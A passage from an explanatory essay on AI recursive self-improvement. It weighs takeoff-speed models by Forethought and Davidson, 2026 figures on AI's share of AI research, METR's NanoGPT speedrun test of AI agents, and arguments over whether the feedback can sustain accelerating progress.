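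The median of 1.2 for r also comes from several guesses. Forethought began with the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 and doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable models. It then raised the figure to 4 to account for improvements made after initial training. It lowered this to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would be stuck at one scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before AI takes over the research. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start, so the evidence doesn't establish that r will be above 1.

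The distance to the limit is even less certain. Forethought supposes that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10^28 operations to train, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought guesses that better data and better learning methods could improve efficiency by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10.

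Two changes to the model did not alter the main conclusion. Allowing for retraining hardly affected the results. When AI took over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, although that version also used more optimistic values for r and the distance to the limit. Faster growth in hardware would make progress quicker than in the simulation, and pauses for safety checks would make it slower.

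An earlier model by Davidson included growing hardware and partial automation, and projected more gradual progress. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* reports that, in Davidson's model, the median time for AI to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The two models cover different periods, since Davidson's starts well before AI can replace its own developers. A takeoff could be gradual over the whole period and still be very steep at the end.

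### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

AI already contributes to AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily make research much faster. If the tasks were of equal size and Claude did its share instantly, all the work would take 26 percent less time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times.

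Other figures from the companies are larger but harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which the economists think is very likely too high. They also cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by coding models grew 100-fold in six months. These figures show how much the companies use AI, but discoveries may not increase in proportion to the amount of code produced.

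Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Its *When AI builds itself* describes AI as already speeding up the company's work, but says "We are not there yet" about a system that could design its own successor without human help. METR analyzed Anthropic's internal records and found that the scores of the company's models had recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before. But more compute, better data and human ideas could also have contributed to that speedup, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

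In July 2026 METR also tested how much AI agents could achieve on their own by comparing them with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR concluded from interviews and estimates of the work behind each record that a 1 percent improvement required roughly 16 hours of skilled work, or about $2,500.

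It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. For each model it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement. The AI is a better buy than people only on budgets below that amount.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were only random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1 percent, with a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 percent, with a horizon of $3,300. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest. Its maintainer thought about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's were good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR concluded that AI working alone had so far barely affected progress in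 the contest.

The test leaves out people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it, and METR's set-up probably wasted money on unnecessary experiments. The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1 percent improvement really costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

Another METR result is slight evidence against the claim that problems always get harder. The human effort needed for a 1 percent improvement stayed about the same while contestants roughly doubled the training speed. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

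### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues traced the effects of a small improvement to see whether the feedback was strong enough to keep accelerating progress. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, that 0.065-point rise adds about 1 percent to research effort. They estimate that this produces another 1 percent gain in efficiency, so the process sustains itself. If each point raises productivity by less than 15 percent, each round adds less than the one before.

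They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the Anthropic survey suggests, it rose about 9 percent per point. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

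That conclusion could easily change with different inputs. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they actually become ten times as efficient, as Ho guesses for all stages of training, and research effort grew at the assumed rate, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the feedback is already strong enough. But the fourfold gain applies to people's work, and salaries may be only about a third of the cost of developing a model. Counting just that third reduces the 9 percent to about 3. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation a loose first draft and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

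The acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI may get better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, without getting equally good at choosing what to study or running a business. Some things that are easy to improve at first, such as how fully a program uses its chips, also have limited room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up until it reaches a part of the work that AI can't improve.

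The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Such tasks are a useful check on general benchmarks, because an explosion would eventually have to show up in research ability. But one company's set of tasks is a small sample, and results could stay flat for some time if models still lacked one skill that most of the tasks require. Overall, the 2026 evidence shows AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work, with a smaller and less certain effect on how fast AI improves.

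### How this route relates to code length

Recursive self-improvement does not require a short program or a single insight. It could begin with a system built from millions of lines of code and thousands of separate discoveries, as long as that system was good enough at research. Eth and Davidson assume only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, with no discontinuous step in capability.

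AI that improves its own code could even make the code longer. Forethought points out that evolution had to fit the brain's learning method into the genome, whereas AI could write far more complicated methods, and guesses that this might make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. If so, the most capable systems would be too complicated for any person to have written, and their lead would come from the amount of research behind them.

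Byrnes, by contrast, expects a sharp takeoff even if AI does nothing to improve itself, because he thinks people will need very little further research once the right learning method begins to work. AI systems doing research could also find that method before people do. The discoverer would then more likely be a company that can run millions of such systems than a small group working in obscurity. Forethought accepts that its simulation underestimates the chance of extremely fast progress because it leaves out radical new methods of this kind.
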